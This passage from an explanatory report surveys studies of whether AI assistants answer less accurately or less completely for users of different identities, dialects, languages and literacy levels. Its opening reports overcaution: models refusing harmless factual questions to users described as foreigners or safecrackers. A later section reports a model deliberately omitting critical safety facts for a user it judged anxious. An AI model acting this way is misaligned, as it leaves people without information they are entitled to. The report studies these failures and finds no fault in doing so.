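Akpinar and colleagues then examined 2,000 cases in which the description changed whether the answer was correct. In 868, the model responded that it did not know something it could answer without the description. In 206, it declined to answer because the question seemed irrelevant to the asker. One model refused to tell a user described as a safecracker which country's parliament is called the Vouli (Greece's), on the grounds that it could not help with illegal activities. The accuracy figures count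 these responses as wrong, so they mix refusals with false answers.

The same researchers also varied how well the asker could read. Claude 3 Sonnet answered 31.0% of the biomedical questions correctly for beginning readers and 40.8% for advanced ones. The newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 51.1% and 52.2% on those questions, but on a set of very hard science questions it scored 48.5% for beginning readers and 53.8% for advanced ones. The prompts behind all of these figures included a simple instruction to answer objectively, which generally reduced the effect of descriptions.

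In the most recent retest, *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) asked five models, including GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 100 everyday questions. The study used a different measure, the share of answers that left out at least one critical fact, such as the danger of carbon monoxide when someone asks where to put a generator. With no identity cue, this share ranged from 4% to 16%. Cahyono then added one line to the assistant's memory saying that the user was a second-language speaker, had left school at 15, had a low income or had dyslexia.

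The effects were small. The two largest, both with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, were 8 points for second-language speakers and 7 points for dyslexia. Most of the 20 combinations of model and description showed no clear effect. Cahyono had predicted a rise of at least 10 points for two of the models and reported that the prediction failed. But each combination had only 100 answers, so the test could easily have missed a difference of a few points.

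The tests differ in more than the age of the models, so they don't show that developers have fixed the problem. A single plain line is a much weaker cue than a paragraph of broken English about village life, and leaving out a warning is a different failure from choosing the wrong exam answer. Running the original biographies and questions on current models would check this directly.

A null result on refusals has a similar limit. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) asked models for career advice on behalf of eight identity groups, with 30 prompts for each, and found no refusals. But a group with a true refusal rate of almost 10% could still get no refusals in 30 prompts. Career advice is also harmless, whereas many of Claude's refusals to foreigners were about weapons, drugs or anatomy.

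### Names, profiles and memory

Assistants in real products receive cues about a user's identity even when the prompt contains no biography. The user's account may include a name, and many assistants save notes about users and insert them into later conversations.

Researchers can easily test whether a user's name affects the answer by sending the same prompt twice and changing only the name. Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI did this in 2024, using names as stand-ins for gender and race. According to Akpinar and colleagues, Eloundou's team found harmful gender stereotypes in open-ended creative tasks. Tasks such as writing a story have no correct answer, so this finding is about stereotypes, not reliability. A reliability test would attach the names to questions with known correct answers.

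A result for names may not hold for other cues. A model that treats "Jamal" and "Greg" alike could still treat two dialects differently. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared several ways of signaling the same group and found that they affected models differently.

Memory carries much more information than a name. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, studied factual errors that appear only when a model has access to a user's history. For a question x and a history u, they define

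H(x, u) = 1 if the model answers x correctly without u but wrongly with u, and 0 otherwise.

This counts the lost questions in a fixed-question test but not the gained ones, so the average of H can be larger than the net fall in accuracy.

To see how such errors might spread, Sun and colleagues had small language models play students and larger ones play teachers. The students asked their teachers about 100 facts they did not know, then answered the questions themselves. Students whose teacher had access to a user's history were on average 10.5% less accurate than students whose teacher had none. All the models were fairly small open ones from 2024, and a human student might check a doubtful answer elsewhere.

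Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models with a user profile, with retrieved memories, with both and with neither. They wrote memories that were related to the subject of the question but didn't help answer it. Accuracy on standard reasoning questions fell most when the model had a profile. The paper's headline figures, average deteriorations of 45.9%, 41.7% and 61.7%, measure irrelevant personal references, a narrower range of suggestions and excessive agreement with the user, not increases in wrong answers.

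A remembered preference can affect answer quality more than the user's identity does. In Cahyono's test, the memory "Prefers short, simple answers" raised the share of answers missing a critical fact from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, from 7% to 23% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. Most of the effect came from the answers being shorter, though the models cut optional details more than critical ones.

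Describing the user as anxious and bad with numbers also led to omissions, even though the description contained no request. As a control, which the biography experiments lacked, Cahyono tested three irrelevant lines of similar length. Those lines alone raised Gemini's omission rate from 16% to 28%. The anxious description added another 10 points for Gemini, 12 for DeepSeek and 7 for Claude Haiku, but had no clear additional effect on the other two models. Without this control, more than half of the increase for Gemini would have been wrongly attributed to the anxious description rather than to the added text.

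These results imply a gap between groups only if the groups differ in what assistants remember about them, which could easily happen. If second-language speakers ask for short, simple answers more often than native speakers do, a model will leave out more warnings when answering them, even if it ignores that English is their second language.

### Dialect and fluency

People can also reveal their group through how they write, without stating it. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared stated identity with dialect on Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B. They gave the models 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics and asked for a one-sentence response to each. In some prompts the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man. In others the user stated no identity but wrote the instruction in African American English,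 Singapore English or standard American English.

The models refused more often when users said they were Black. When the instruction was in African American English, refusals fell almost to zero, and the responses were slightly closer in meaning to the original Wikipedia text. Singapore English had a similar effect. However, the models also expressed more negative views on sensitive subjects when the instruction was in dialect.

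The test measured how closely a response resembled a reference text, not its accuracy, so a response could score well and still get a date or a name wrong. The researchers, with help from a language model, wrote one instruction for each dialect and checked it against linguistic descriptions, but left the rest of the prompt in standard English. A stricter test would rewrite whole questions, ask speakers of the dialect to confirm that the meaning had not changed, and then mark the answers against a key. Even then, the rewritten questions would not be the same as those a speaker would ask.

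Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, studied fluency in more detail. They began with real requests that Chinese speakers had sent to chatbots, mostly for help with writing. A language model translated each request into English several times, at skill levels from 1 to 4 on five qualities: content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation). The researchers gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and another model rated the responses from 1 to 5.

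More fluent requests got better responses. A one-point improvement in one quality of the prompt was associated with a response rating 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. Going from the lowest level to the highest on a single quality would correspond to a difference of about 0.1 to 0.4 points. For comparison, a model with ten times as many parameters scored about 0.21 points higher. The models tended to match the user's weak organization or limited vocabulary, but they did not copy spelling mistakes.

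Part of this effect may come from missing information rather than poor English. A request that scores low on "content" is vague or undeveloped, so the model has less to work with, and a human assistant would probably write a worse draft too. The result for mechanics is harder to explain this way, since a misspelled request can contain all the same information. The ratings also matched human ratings only moderately (a correlation of 0.55). Because they measure general quality, they show that less fluent users get weaker drafts but not whether those drafts contain more false facts.

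### The same question in another language

Translating a benchmark allows a cleaner test because the answer key stays the same. *KatotohananQA* (2025) is a Filipino version of TruthfulQA. Average accuracy across the models in the study was 94.72% in English and 83.87% in Filipino, so the error rate was about three times as high in Filipino. But GPT-5 scored the same in both languages, while DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drops. A user's choice of assistant could therefore matter as much as the language.

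A translated question may be harder than the original because the translator made it clumsy or ambiguous. One solution is to give the translated question to people as well. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) compared the reading comprehension of three models and human readers in 12 languages. Of the 36 combinations of model and language, only GPT-4o in Spanish and DeepSeek-V3 in Italian came close to human accuracy. Since neither was in English, it isn't safe to assume that models always work best in English. Developers have since replaced GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

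In June 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organization that studies extremism and disinformation, tested how six assistants answered questions about voting in English and Spanish. For its report, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), the team wrote 20 questions for each of ten US states and asked them in both languages, which produced 2,400 responses. Fifteen of the 20 were ordinary voter questions, such as how to vote by mail, and the other five contained a false or misleading claim. The team prepared full answers from official sources, and seven analysts marked the responses to the ordinary questions with help from a language model.

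On the ordinary questions, 71% of English responses were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of Spanish ones. Outdated or false information appeared in 12% of English responses and 18% of Spanish ones, and that six-point difference accounts for about a third of the gap. The rest came from Spanish answers that were correct but left out a deadline, an exception or a document that the voter would need. For the simple question "Can I vote by mail?", 77% of English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 42% of Spanish ones.

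All six models did worse in Spanish, though by very different amounts:

| Model | Accurate and complete in English | Drop in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 7 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | more than 20 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 10 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 14 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | more than 20 points |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | more than 20 points |

The overall gap is far too large to be chance. The figures for single models are less certain, because each model answered only 150 ordinary questions per language and answered each question only once. GPT-5.5's seven-point drop could be partly or entirely chance. Even with that drop, GPT-5.5 did better in Spanish than four of the other models did in English.

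The gap almost disappeared on questions with a false or misleading claim, where the models rejected the claim in 91% of English responses and 89% of Spanish ones. De la Fuente and colleagues point out that many of these claims had received heavy news coverage and fact-checking, which gave the models plenty of material to use. A test with only famous false claims would not have revealed the problem with everyday voting rules.

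The researchers deliberately chose states with recent legal changes, lawsuits or past controversies, so the study describes difficult conditions rather than typical ones. They reached five of the models through a programming interface instead of the apps that voters use. Developers could also have improved their products by the time ISD published the results in September, two months before the elections. The test varied only the language, so it doesn't show how often Spanish-speaking voters ask such questions or act on the answers.

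### Speaking instead of typing

A voice assistant can fail before its language model starts to answer, because the model receives only the text that speech recognition produces. If Samuel says that his child weighs fifteen kilograms and the software transcribes "fifty", the model may calculate the dose correctly for the wrong weight. The first section described gaps in recognition accuracy for African American English and for accents from around the world. These add to any gap in the quality of the model's answers.

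If wrong transcripts never lead to right answers, then

reliability = share of questions heard correctly × accuracy on those questions.

Suppose a model gives everyone the right answer to 95% of the spoken questions that speech recognition software transcribes correctly, and a wrong answer to the rest of their questions. If the software correctly transcribes 98% of one group's questions and 85% of another's, the model answers 93% of the first group's questions correctly and 81% of the second's. A test with typed questions would show no gap.

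*Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 400 studies and found higher error rates for several groups, including speakers of regional dialects and people who learned the language later in life. Voice assistants often fail for people who stutter. Systems also have to detect when a speaker has finished, and one designed for the short pauses of a typical adult will cut off someone who needs longer to find a word. The model then receives only part of the question, even if the software transcribed that part correctly.

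### Proposed causes

The first possible cause is that some languages and dialects are rare in the text models learn from. Haq and Saldías cite research by Deas and colleagues, which found that African American English made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major collections of training text, and that automatic filters for quality and offensive language removed it disproportionately. This research shows that the dialect is scarce, but not how many wrong answers the scarcity causes. Measuring that would require training otherwise identical models on different amounts of the missing text.

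Human raters may also contribute. After the initial training, developers usually have people compare answers, train a "reward model" to predict their preferences, and then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm their mistakes, and that a model could then learn to give such answers to people who seem uneducated. There is some evidence that reward models treat dialects differently. According to Haq and Saldías, Mire and colleagues found that reward models were on average 4% less accurate on text in African American English and often preferred other text to it. Mire and colleagues tested the reward models, not the answers that users eventually get.

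Another possibility is that the model infers what the asker can understand and adjusts its answer. Cahyono looked for evidence of this in the reasoning that some models write before they answer. In 16 of the 18 cases where DeepSeek V4 Pro had a memory of an anxious user and left out a critical fact, its reasoning included a plan to omit something for that user's sake. GPT-6 Luna's reasoning included no such plan for any of its incomplete answers. The explanation therefore fits DeepSeek V4 Pro well but has no support in GPT-6 Luna, although written reasoning may not reveal everything that affects an answer.

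A model can also respond differently to a dialect without inferring the writer's race. *Different Demographic Cues* asked models to guess the user's race from the same prompts. OLMo-2, an open model, never guessed that a writer of African American English was Black, yet its answers changed more with dialect than those of any other model in the study. Removing its ability to infer race would probably not have eliminated that difference.

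Sun and colleagues propose that a user's history shifts the model's internal state away from the state that produces the correct fact. They found larger shifts when the history led to a false answer than when the answer stayed true. They then built a detector for harmful shifts and reversed the ones it found, which restored much of the lost accuracy. Because changing the suspected cause reduced the errors, this is stronger evidence than a correlation, though only for small models and errors due to memory.

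The Spanish gap in voting answers may have a simpler cause, which is that the models searched the web less often when the question was in Spanish. ISD found that responses that cited no source, probably because the model had not searched, were complete only a third of the time, and less than a tenth of the time in Spanish. But the models may instead have skipped the search on questions they would have answered badly anyway. A developer could find out by forcing a search for every question in both languages and measuring the gap again.

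## What happens when real people from different groups use the same assistant?

A fixed-question test gives the assistant every fact it needs, in a researcher's words. Real users choose their own words, leave things out, misread replies and sometimes give up. A parent might ask for a dose without mentioning the child's weight, or get the right figure and measure it with the wrong spoon. In a live study, people use the assistant to complete a task and researchers score the outcome. The score depends on both the person and the assistant, so two groups can get different results even if the assistant answers identical questions identically.

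### What gets lost in a conversation

A randomized trial led from the University of Oxford shows how large this loss can be. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, chose the service they thought was right on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions that might be involved. The researchers assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+, or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted.

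When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right service in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

Part of the loss came before the models answered. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, often because people had not told them enough. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with a message that lacked necessary details, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The rest of the loss came afterwards, when people did not pick out the correct suggestion. On average the models offered 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Of the conditions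 that people then listed in their answers, 38.7% were right, so people chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, and one got advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Either loss could be larger in some groups, for example among people who find it hard to describe symptoms in English. Bean and colleagues asked participants about their education, English fluency and experience with language models, but the article reports only pooled results. A breakdown by sex and tests of whether the other traits affected the findings are in a supplement. The researchers matched each arm of the trial to the UK population, so the averages are representative, but they don't show who fell below them.

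In *Helping the Helper* (2026), 34 people aged 63 to 91 rated a language model's solutions to technology problems. More educated participants were more confident about the solutions and more likely to say they could follow them, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.31. This is limited evidence about education, since participants were estimating what they could do and may have been wrong.

### The same shopping tasks by dialect, age and country

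*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) did compare groups. It used tau-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks for AI agents, which are assistants that can take actions as well as answer questions. In one task, the customer wants to swap the desk lamp in an order for the cheapest one available, get the price difference on a gift card, and find out how much that is. A program counts the task as a success only if the shop's database ends up in exactly the right state and the agent has given the customer all the information requested. The agent was always GPT-4o.

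The researchers chose 18 retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. Each participant did two harder tasks and two easier ones. The researchers told participants not to invent facts but otherwise to write as they normally would. The US participants were white people who said they mostly used Standard American English (SAE) and Black people who said they mostly used African American Vernacular English (AAVE), the study's name for African American English. The researchers excluded people who said they mixed the two. Each group had about 40 people, except that the researchers could find only 22 AAVE speakers aged 55 and over.

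| Group | Success with real users | Simulation error (explained below) |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| SAE, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| SAE, 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| SAE, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| AAVE, 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| AAVE, 55 and over (22 people) | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
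| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The average for all US participants was 45.2%, but the dialect groups differed by 11.2 points. To see whether other differences explained this gap, Seshadri and colleagues fitted a regression that controlled for age, education, experience with AI, how often people used it, and task difficulty. The regression also accounted for each person doing four tasks. The gap remained and was not plausibly due to chance (p < 0.001). With the other factors held equal, SAE speakers' odds of success were about 1.8 times those of AAVE speakers.

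The raw dialect gap was 8 points among people aged 18 to 34, 12 points among those aged 35 to 54 and 19 points among those aged 55 and over. The paper describes this as a disparity that compounds with age. Its separate regressions support a gap in each of the two older groups, but they don't test whether one gap is larger than the other. A calculation from the published figures indicates that the difference between those two gaps could easily be due to chance, especially since one of the four cells has only 22 people. The evidence for a dialect gap is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it grows with age.

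Differences between countries were not statistically significant (every p-value was above 0.49). But with 40 people per country, the study could have missed a real difference of ten points, so the agent may not have worked equally well everywhere. Participants had to describe themselves as at least proficient in English, so the study doesn't measure how well the agent works for people who struggle with the language.

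The comparison can't separate dialect from race, because the two always went together in the US sample. The paper also doesn't report how much AAVE appeared in the messages people typed. By simple measures the two groups wrote alike, averaging 12.6 and 12.4 words per message and using words such as "please" in 19.1% and 19.7% of messages.

The agent took the right kind of action with a wrong detail, such as the wrong item or payment method, in 39.0% of tasks with AAVE speakers and 25.2% with SAE speakers. Other kinds of error differed much less between the groups. Details may therefore have been lost between customer and agent, though the figures don't show which of them was responsible. The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with real people and blamed the user for 28, the agent for 11, both for five and something else for one. They didn't divide these by dialect, so it is unclear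 whether the agent misunderstood AAVE speakers more often or whether those speakers strayed from the instructions more often.

### Simulated users as stand-ins for people

Most tests of agents involve no people. A simulated user, a language model playing a customer, gets the instructions and chats with the agent. Seshadri and colleagues used GPT-4o for this role too, and sorted their 18 tasks by how often the agent succeeded in five simulated runs. This gave six levels, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points, and the average success rate across the tasks was 50%.

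To measure how well these simulated users predicted results with people, the researchers took the difference between the two success rates at each level and averaged the differences:

simulation error = Σ w_i × |success with people at level i − success with simulated users at level i|

Here w_i is the share of the people's tasks at level i. The paper calls this an "expected calibration error", but it compares two success rates and doesn't involve confidence, so "simulation error" is a clearer name. The vertical bars mean that an overestimate at one level cannot cancel an underestimate at another. Suppose simulated users succeed on 20% of hard tasks and 80% of easy ones, while people succeed on 40% and 60%. Both averages are 50%, but the simulation error is 20 points.

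In the study, too, SAE speakers' average success was 50.6%, almost exactly the simulated 50%, yet their simulation error was 11.7 points. On tasks where the agent always failed with simulated users, US participants of both dialects succeeded 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, they succeeded only 39.0% of the time. Part of this mismatch comes from the small number of simulated runs. An agent with a true success rate of 13% has about an even chance of failing five times in a row, so some of the "0%" tasks were probably not impossible for simulated users either. But the study compared every group with the same simulated figures, so the small number of runs can't easily explain why the simulation error was 8.6 points higher for AAVE speakers.

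A developer who had run only the simulation would have seen a success rate of 50%, which is about right for SAE speakers but more than ten points too high for AAVE speakers. The result would not have shown this difference, because a standard simulation has only one kind of user. More careful scoring doesn't solve this. Caban (2026) points out in *Measurement Without Validity* that even when several judges agree about simulated conversations, the conversations themselves may be distorted.

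The agent's success rate also depends on which model simulates the user. Across the benchmark's 115 retail tasks, the same GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. That difference is almost as large as the gap between the dialects.

Evidence from a newer agent suggests that simulated customers are often too easy to serve. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the US complete 165 retail and airline tasks with GPT-5.2 as the agent, then repeated the tasks with 31 models as the customer. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. In one task, a person who wanted to return an air purifier gave his name and postcode in a sentence fragment, couldn't identify the order and took eight turns to finish.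 GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full, polite sentences and finished in three. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29% of people's messages and 1% of GPT-4o's. The paper gives no results by user group, and 89% of its participants spoke English as their main language.

In the same study, participants considered 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures to be successes. Some of them probably missed a mistake, while in other cases the program may have rejected a reasonable solution. Seshadri and colleagues used the same kind of program, so they might have found a different gap if they had relied on participants' own judgments.

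### The case for simulation

Researchers have good practical reasons to use simulated users. Four tasks took Seshadri and colleagues' participants 35 to 40 minutes, and people in some groups were hard to find. A simulated user costs little and can repeat the same task hundreds of times without learning from the first attempt, so it is convenient for checking each new version of an agent. If its flaws affect two versions equally, the simulation may still correctly show which is better, even when both scores are too high. But in simulation, an update that helps only customers who write complete, polite messages would look like an improvement for everyone.

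Simulation error should also be compared with how much people differ from each other. Zhou and colleagues had three separate batches of people do the same tasks and found an error of 8.1 points between batches. GPT-4o's error as a simulated user was not much worse, at 9.6 points, while GPT-5.1's was 17.2. A good simulated user can therefore come close to predicting success rates for a mostly English-speaking US sample, but it may not do so for a group the sample barely includes.

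One proposed remedy is to give the simulated user a persona that matches the group, but results so far are mixed. Seshadri and colleagues told the model, for example, that it was Ramesh from Mumbai. Simulation error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants, rose by 8.6 for Kenyans and hardly changed for Nigerians. The agent succeeded with 55.6% of the simulated Indians and 47.8% of the simulated Nigerians, a gap about three times as large as the one between real participants from those countries. Personas could therefore make a very small gap look large to a developer.

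Changing the simulated user's behavior also had mixed effects. When the researchers told it to be less polite, simulation error fell from 20.3 to 15.4 points for AAVE speakers but rose from 11.7 to 14.1 for SAE speakers. The errors were now about equal, but the simulation still produced a single success rate for both groups, so it could not show the 11-point gap between them. Zhou and colleagues tried a more detailed prompt on 50 tasks, asking GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and push back after mistakes. Its simulation error rose from 18 to 29 points. Both experiments were small, and better personas may still work, but confirming that would require comparing them with real members of the group.

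In medicine, the simulated patients poorly predicted how even the average person would do. Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with GPT-4o playing the patient, and it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Its performance on a given scenario was unrelated to people's. Its results also varied less than theirs. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, it chose the right service in either all ten attempts or none.

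Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulation for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. To detect a gap between groups, the human study would need enough people from each group, which would bring back much of the cost that simulation was meant to avoid.

### Records of real conversations

Companies that run assistants already have records of millions of people using them for their own goals. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, January 2026) analyzed a million Claude.ai conversations from one week in November 2025. Claude itself judged 67% of them successful and estimated how many years of schooling a person would need to understand the user's prompts.

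Success was lower in countries where prompts required more education. It was higher in US states where prompts required more education, but that link disappeared after the analysts controlled for income, type of use and other factors. Anthropic suggests that people in more educated countries may attempt harder tasks, which would be a mix effect. These figures measure the education a prompt requires, not the education of the person who wrote it. A professor's request for party snacks would score lower than a physics problem pasted in by a teenager, so the results can't show whether Claude works better for people with more schooling.

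A later report, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), did compare groups of users by experience. During a week in February 2026, people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. Some of that difference arose because they brought different tasks. Among people doing the same narrowly defined task, the difference was about 3 points, and with further controls for factors such as country and model, it was about 4.

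The remaining difference may come from practice, or it may arise because dissatisfied users quit before they could count as experienced, which is also a problem with surveys. Following the same people from the day they sign up, including those who leave, would separate the two explanations.

Another weakness is that Claude judged the conversations. Anthropic compared Claude's verdicts with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations and considers them accurate in direction but not exact. As with ratings, Claude may also miss errors that users don't notice, because a conversation in which Samuel thanks the assistant for a wrong dose can look like a success.

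## If two users get equally confident answers, are the answers equally likely to be right?

Samuel could not tell that his dose was wrong, but he might have checked the leaflet if the assistant had sounded unsure. Confidence can protect people in this way only if it is lower for answers that are more likely to be wrong. The same level of confidence also has to mean the same chance of being right for Samuel as for Anna. If answers marked "80% sure" are right 80% of the time for her but only 50% of the time for him, they give him false reassurance.

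### Calibration within a group

A model is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. It is calibrated within a group if this holds for that group's answers alone:

P(correct | confidence = c, group = g) = c.

In words, among the answers that group g receives at confidence c, the share that are correct should equal c.

A model can be perfectly calibrated overall and miscalibrated in every group. Suppose an assistant gives every answer at 80% confidence, and each user asks one question. Group A makes up 80% of users and gets correct answers 88% of the time. Group B makes up the other 20% and gets correct answers 48% of the time. Then

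overall accuracy = 0.80 × 88% + 0.20 × 48% = 70.4% + 9.6% = 80%.

The assistant is 8 points underconfident for group A and 32 points overconfident for group B, but it looks perfectly calibrated because its confidence equals its accuracy when the groups are combined. People in group B who take its 80% confidence at face value expect one in five answers to be wrong, when more than half are.

As with error rates, the average can hide a large error in a small group. Here the two groups' errors cancel when weighted by group size, since 0.80 × 8 = 0.20 × 32. An assistant that is underconfident by one point for 98% of its users can be overconfident by 49 points for the other 2% and still look perfectly calibrated on average.

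Real models give some answers more confidence than others, so researchers need a summary across levels. The most common is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, they sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, find the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average these differences:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|,

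where n_m is the number of answers in bin m and n is the total. In the example, the ECE is 0 for all users together, 8 points for group A and 32 points for group B. The result depends partly on where the researcher draws the bins, and with few answers a bin can look miscalibrated by chance.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (c_i − y_i)²,

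where c_i is the confidence of answer i, and y_i is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. At 80% confidence, a correct answer adds 0.04 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.64, so the score is 0.112 for group A, 0.352 for group B and 0.16 overall.

A worse Brier score doesn't always mean worse calibration. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard split of the score into calibration error and the remaining variation in whether answers with the same confidence are right. A model that is right 90% of the time and always 90% confident scores 0.09. One that is right 80% of the time and always 80% confident scores 0.16, although its calibration is just as good.

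### Calibrated but unable to tell right from wrong

Even a calibrated model may not show users which answers to doubt. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers 30% of questions correctly and reports 30% confidence every time. The model is well calibrated, with an ECE close to zero, but it has no discrimination, which is the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones.

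The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer from the model has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and chance scores 0.5.

Suppose a model gives three right answers at 90%, 80% and 60% confidence and two wrong answers at 70% and 50%. These make six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The model is more confident in the right answer in five of them, all except the 60% and 70% pair, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

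A model's confidence can also separate right answers from wrong ones well and still be badly calibrated. If half of a model's answers are wrong, and it gives 99% confidence to every right answer and 97% to every wrong one, its AUROC is a perfect 1 but it is far too confident. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) gives a milder case from GPT-3.5, a long-outdated OpenAI model. On multiple-choice questions, its AUROC was 0.778, so its confidence tended to be higher when it was right, but its confidence exceeded its accuracy.

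### Sixteen African languages

In November 2026, Grimbly measured both properties in English and 16 African languages, including Swahili, Hausa and Amharic. The study used open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and its main results come from seven models with at least 7 billion. The main test, AfriMMLU, has 500 exam questions per language, professionally translated from English. Each question has four options, and a model's confidence was the probability it assigned to the letter it chose.

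The models answered 69% of the questions correctly in English and 35% in the African languages. Guessing would get 25% right. The AUROC, which measures how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. Speakers of these African languages would therefore get more wrong answers, and the models' confidence would be less useful for spotting them.

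Grimbly turned this into a practical measure of coverage, the share of questions a model answers when it declines those on which it is least confident. The calculation for each model and language is as follows:

1. Find the model's error rate in English when it answers everything.
2. Rank its answers in the African language from most to least confident.
3. Find the largest share it can answer, starting from the top, without exceeding the English error rate.

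As a formula,

coverage = max {k : error rate among the most confident share k ≤ English error rate}.

To be as safe in these languages as it is in English, a typical model could answer an average of 7.6% of questions (95% interval, 5.1% to 10.4%) and would have to decline the rest. The share was highest in Swahili, at about 20%, and below 10% in most of the languages.

Low accuracy explains only part of this. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B answered 82% of questions correctly in English and 39% in the African languages. If its confidence had ranked every right answer in the African languages above every wrong one, it could have given all its right answers plus enough wrong ones to match its 18% error rate in English. Its coverage would then have been about 48% (39 / 0.82) instead of 7%. For the seven models together, a perfect ranking would have raised coverage from 7.6% to 50.8%, so poor accuracy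 and poor ranking each account for about half of the shortfall from 100%.

These coverage figures are somewhat too high because Grimbly chose each cutoff after seeing which answers were right. A company would have to choose its cutoff using one set of questions, without knowing whether it would work on the next.

Recalibration did not improve coverage. Grimbly used Platt scaling, which fits a curve for each model and language to convert the model's raw confidence into a more accurate figure. The average ECE in the African languages fell from 43 points to about 5, but coverage stayed at 7.5% on the half of the questions set aside for testing. The curve always rises, so it cannot change the order of the answers. If it turns confidences of 95%, 90% and 85% into 45%, 38% and 33%, the same answers still rank highest, with the same mistakes among them. Only a correction that reorders answers, for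 example by using information other than the confidence, could change the coverage. The corrected figures are still useful, because a user who sees 38% has a good reason to look for the answer elsewhere.

Users are more likely to see confidence that a model states in words or numbers than its internal probabilities. Grimbly also asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage. In the African languages, these percentages were even less accurate than the internal probabilities on the same questions, with an ECE of 56 points compared with 43. In English, both had an ECE of 23 points.

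### Is the confidence weaker or are the questions harder?

Models may be worse at judging their own answers in African languages. Or the questions may be harder for them in those languages, and confidence tends to rank answers poorly on hard questions in any language. To separate these explanations, Grimbly changed which English questions served as the comparison. Each question's difficulty was the share of 5,226 other models that got it wrong in English.

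| English questions used for comparison | African AUROC minus English AUROC |
|---|---|
| All questions | −0.22 |
| Only the hardest, until English accuracy is as low as African accuracy | +0.02 |
| The same hard questions in both languages | −0.05 |
| All questions, compared within ten levels of English difficulty | −0.19 |

The gap nearly vanishes when English is restricted to its hardest questions, because the models' confidence does a poor job of separating right answers from wrong ones there too. On the hardest tenth, the English AUROC was only 0.54. Lower accuracy alone does not explain this, since the gap stayed the same when Grimbly removed correct English answers at random until accuracy matched.

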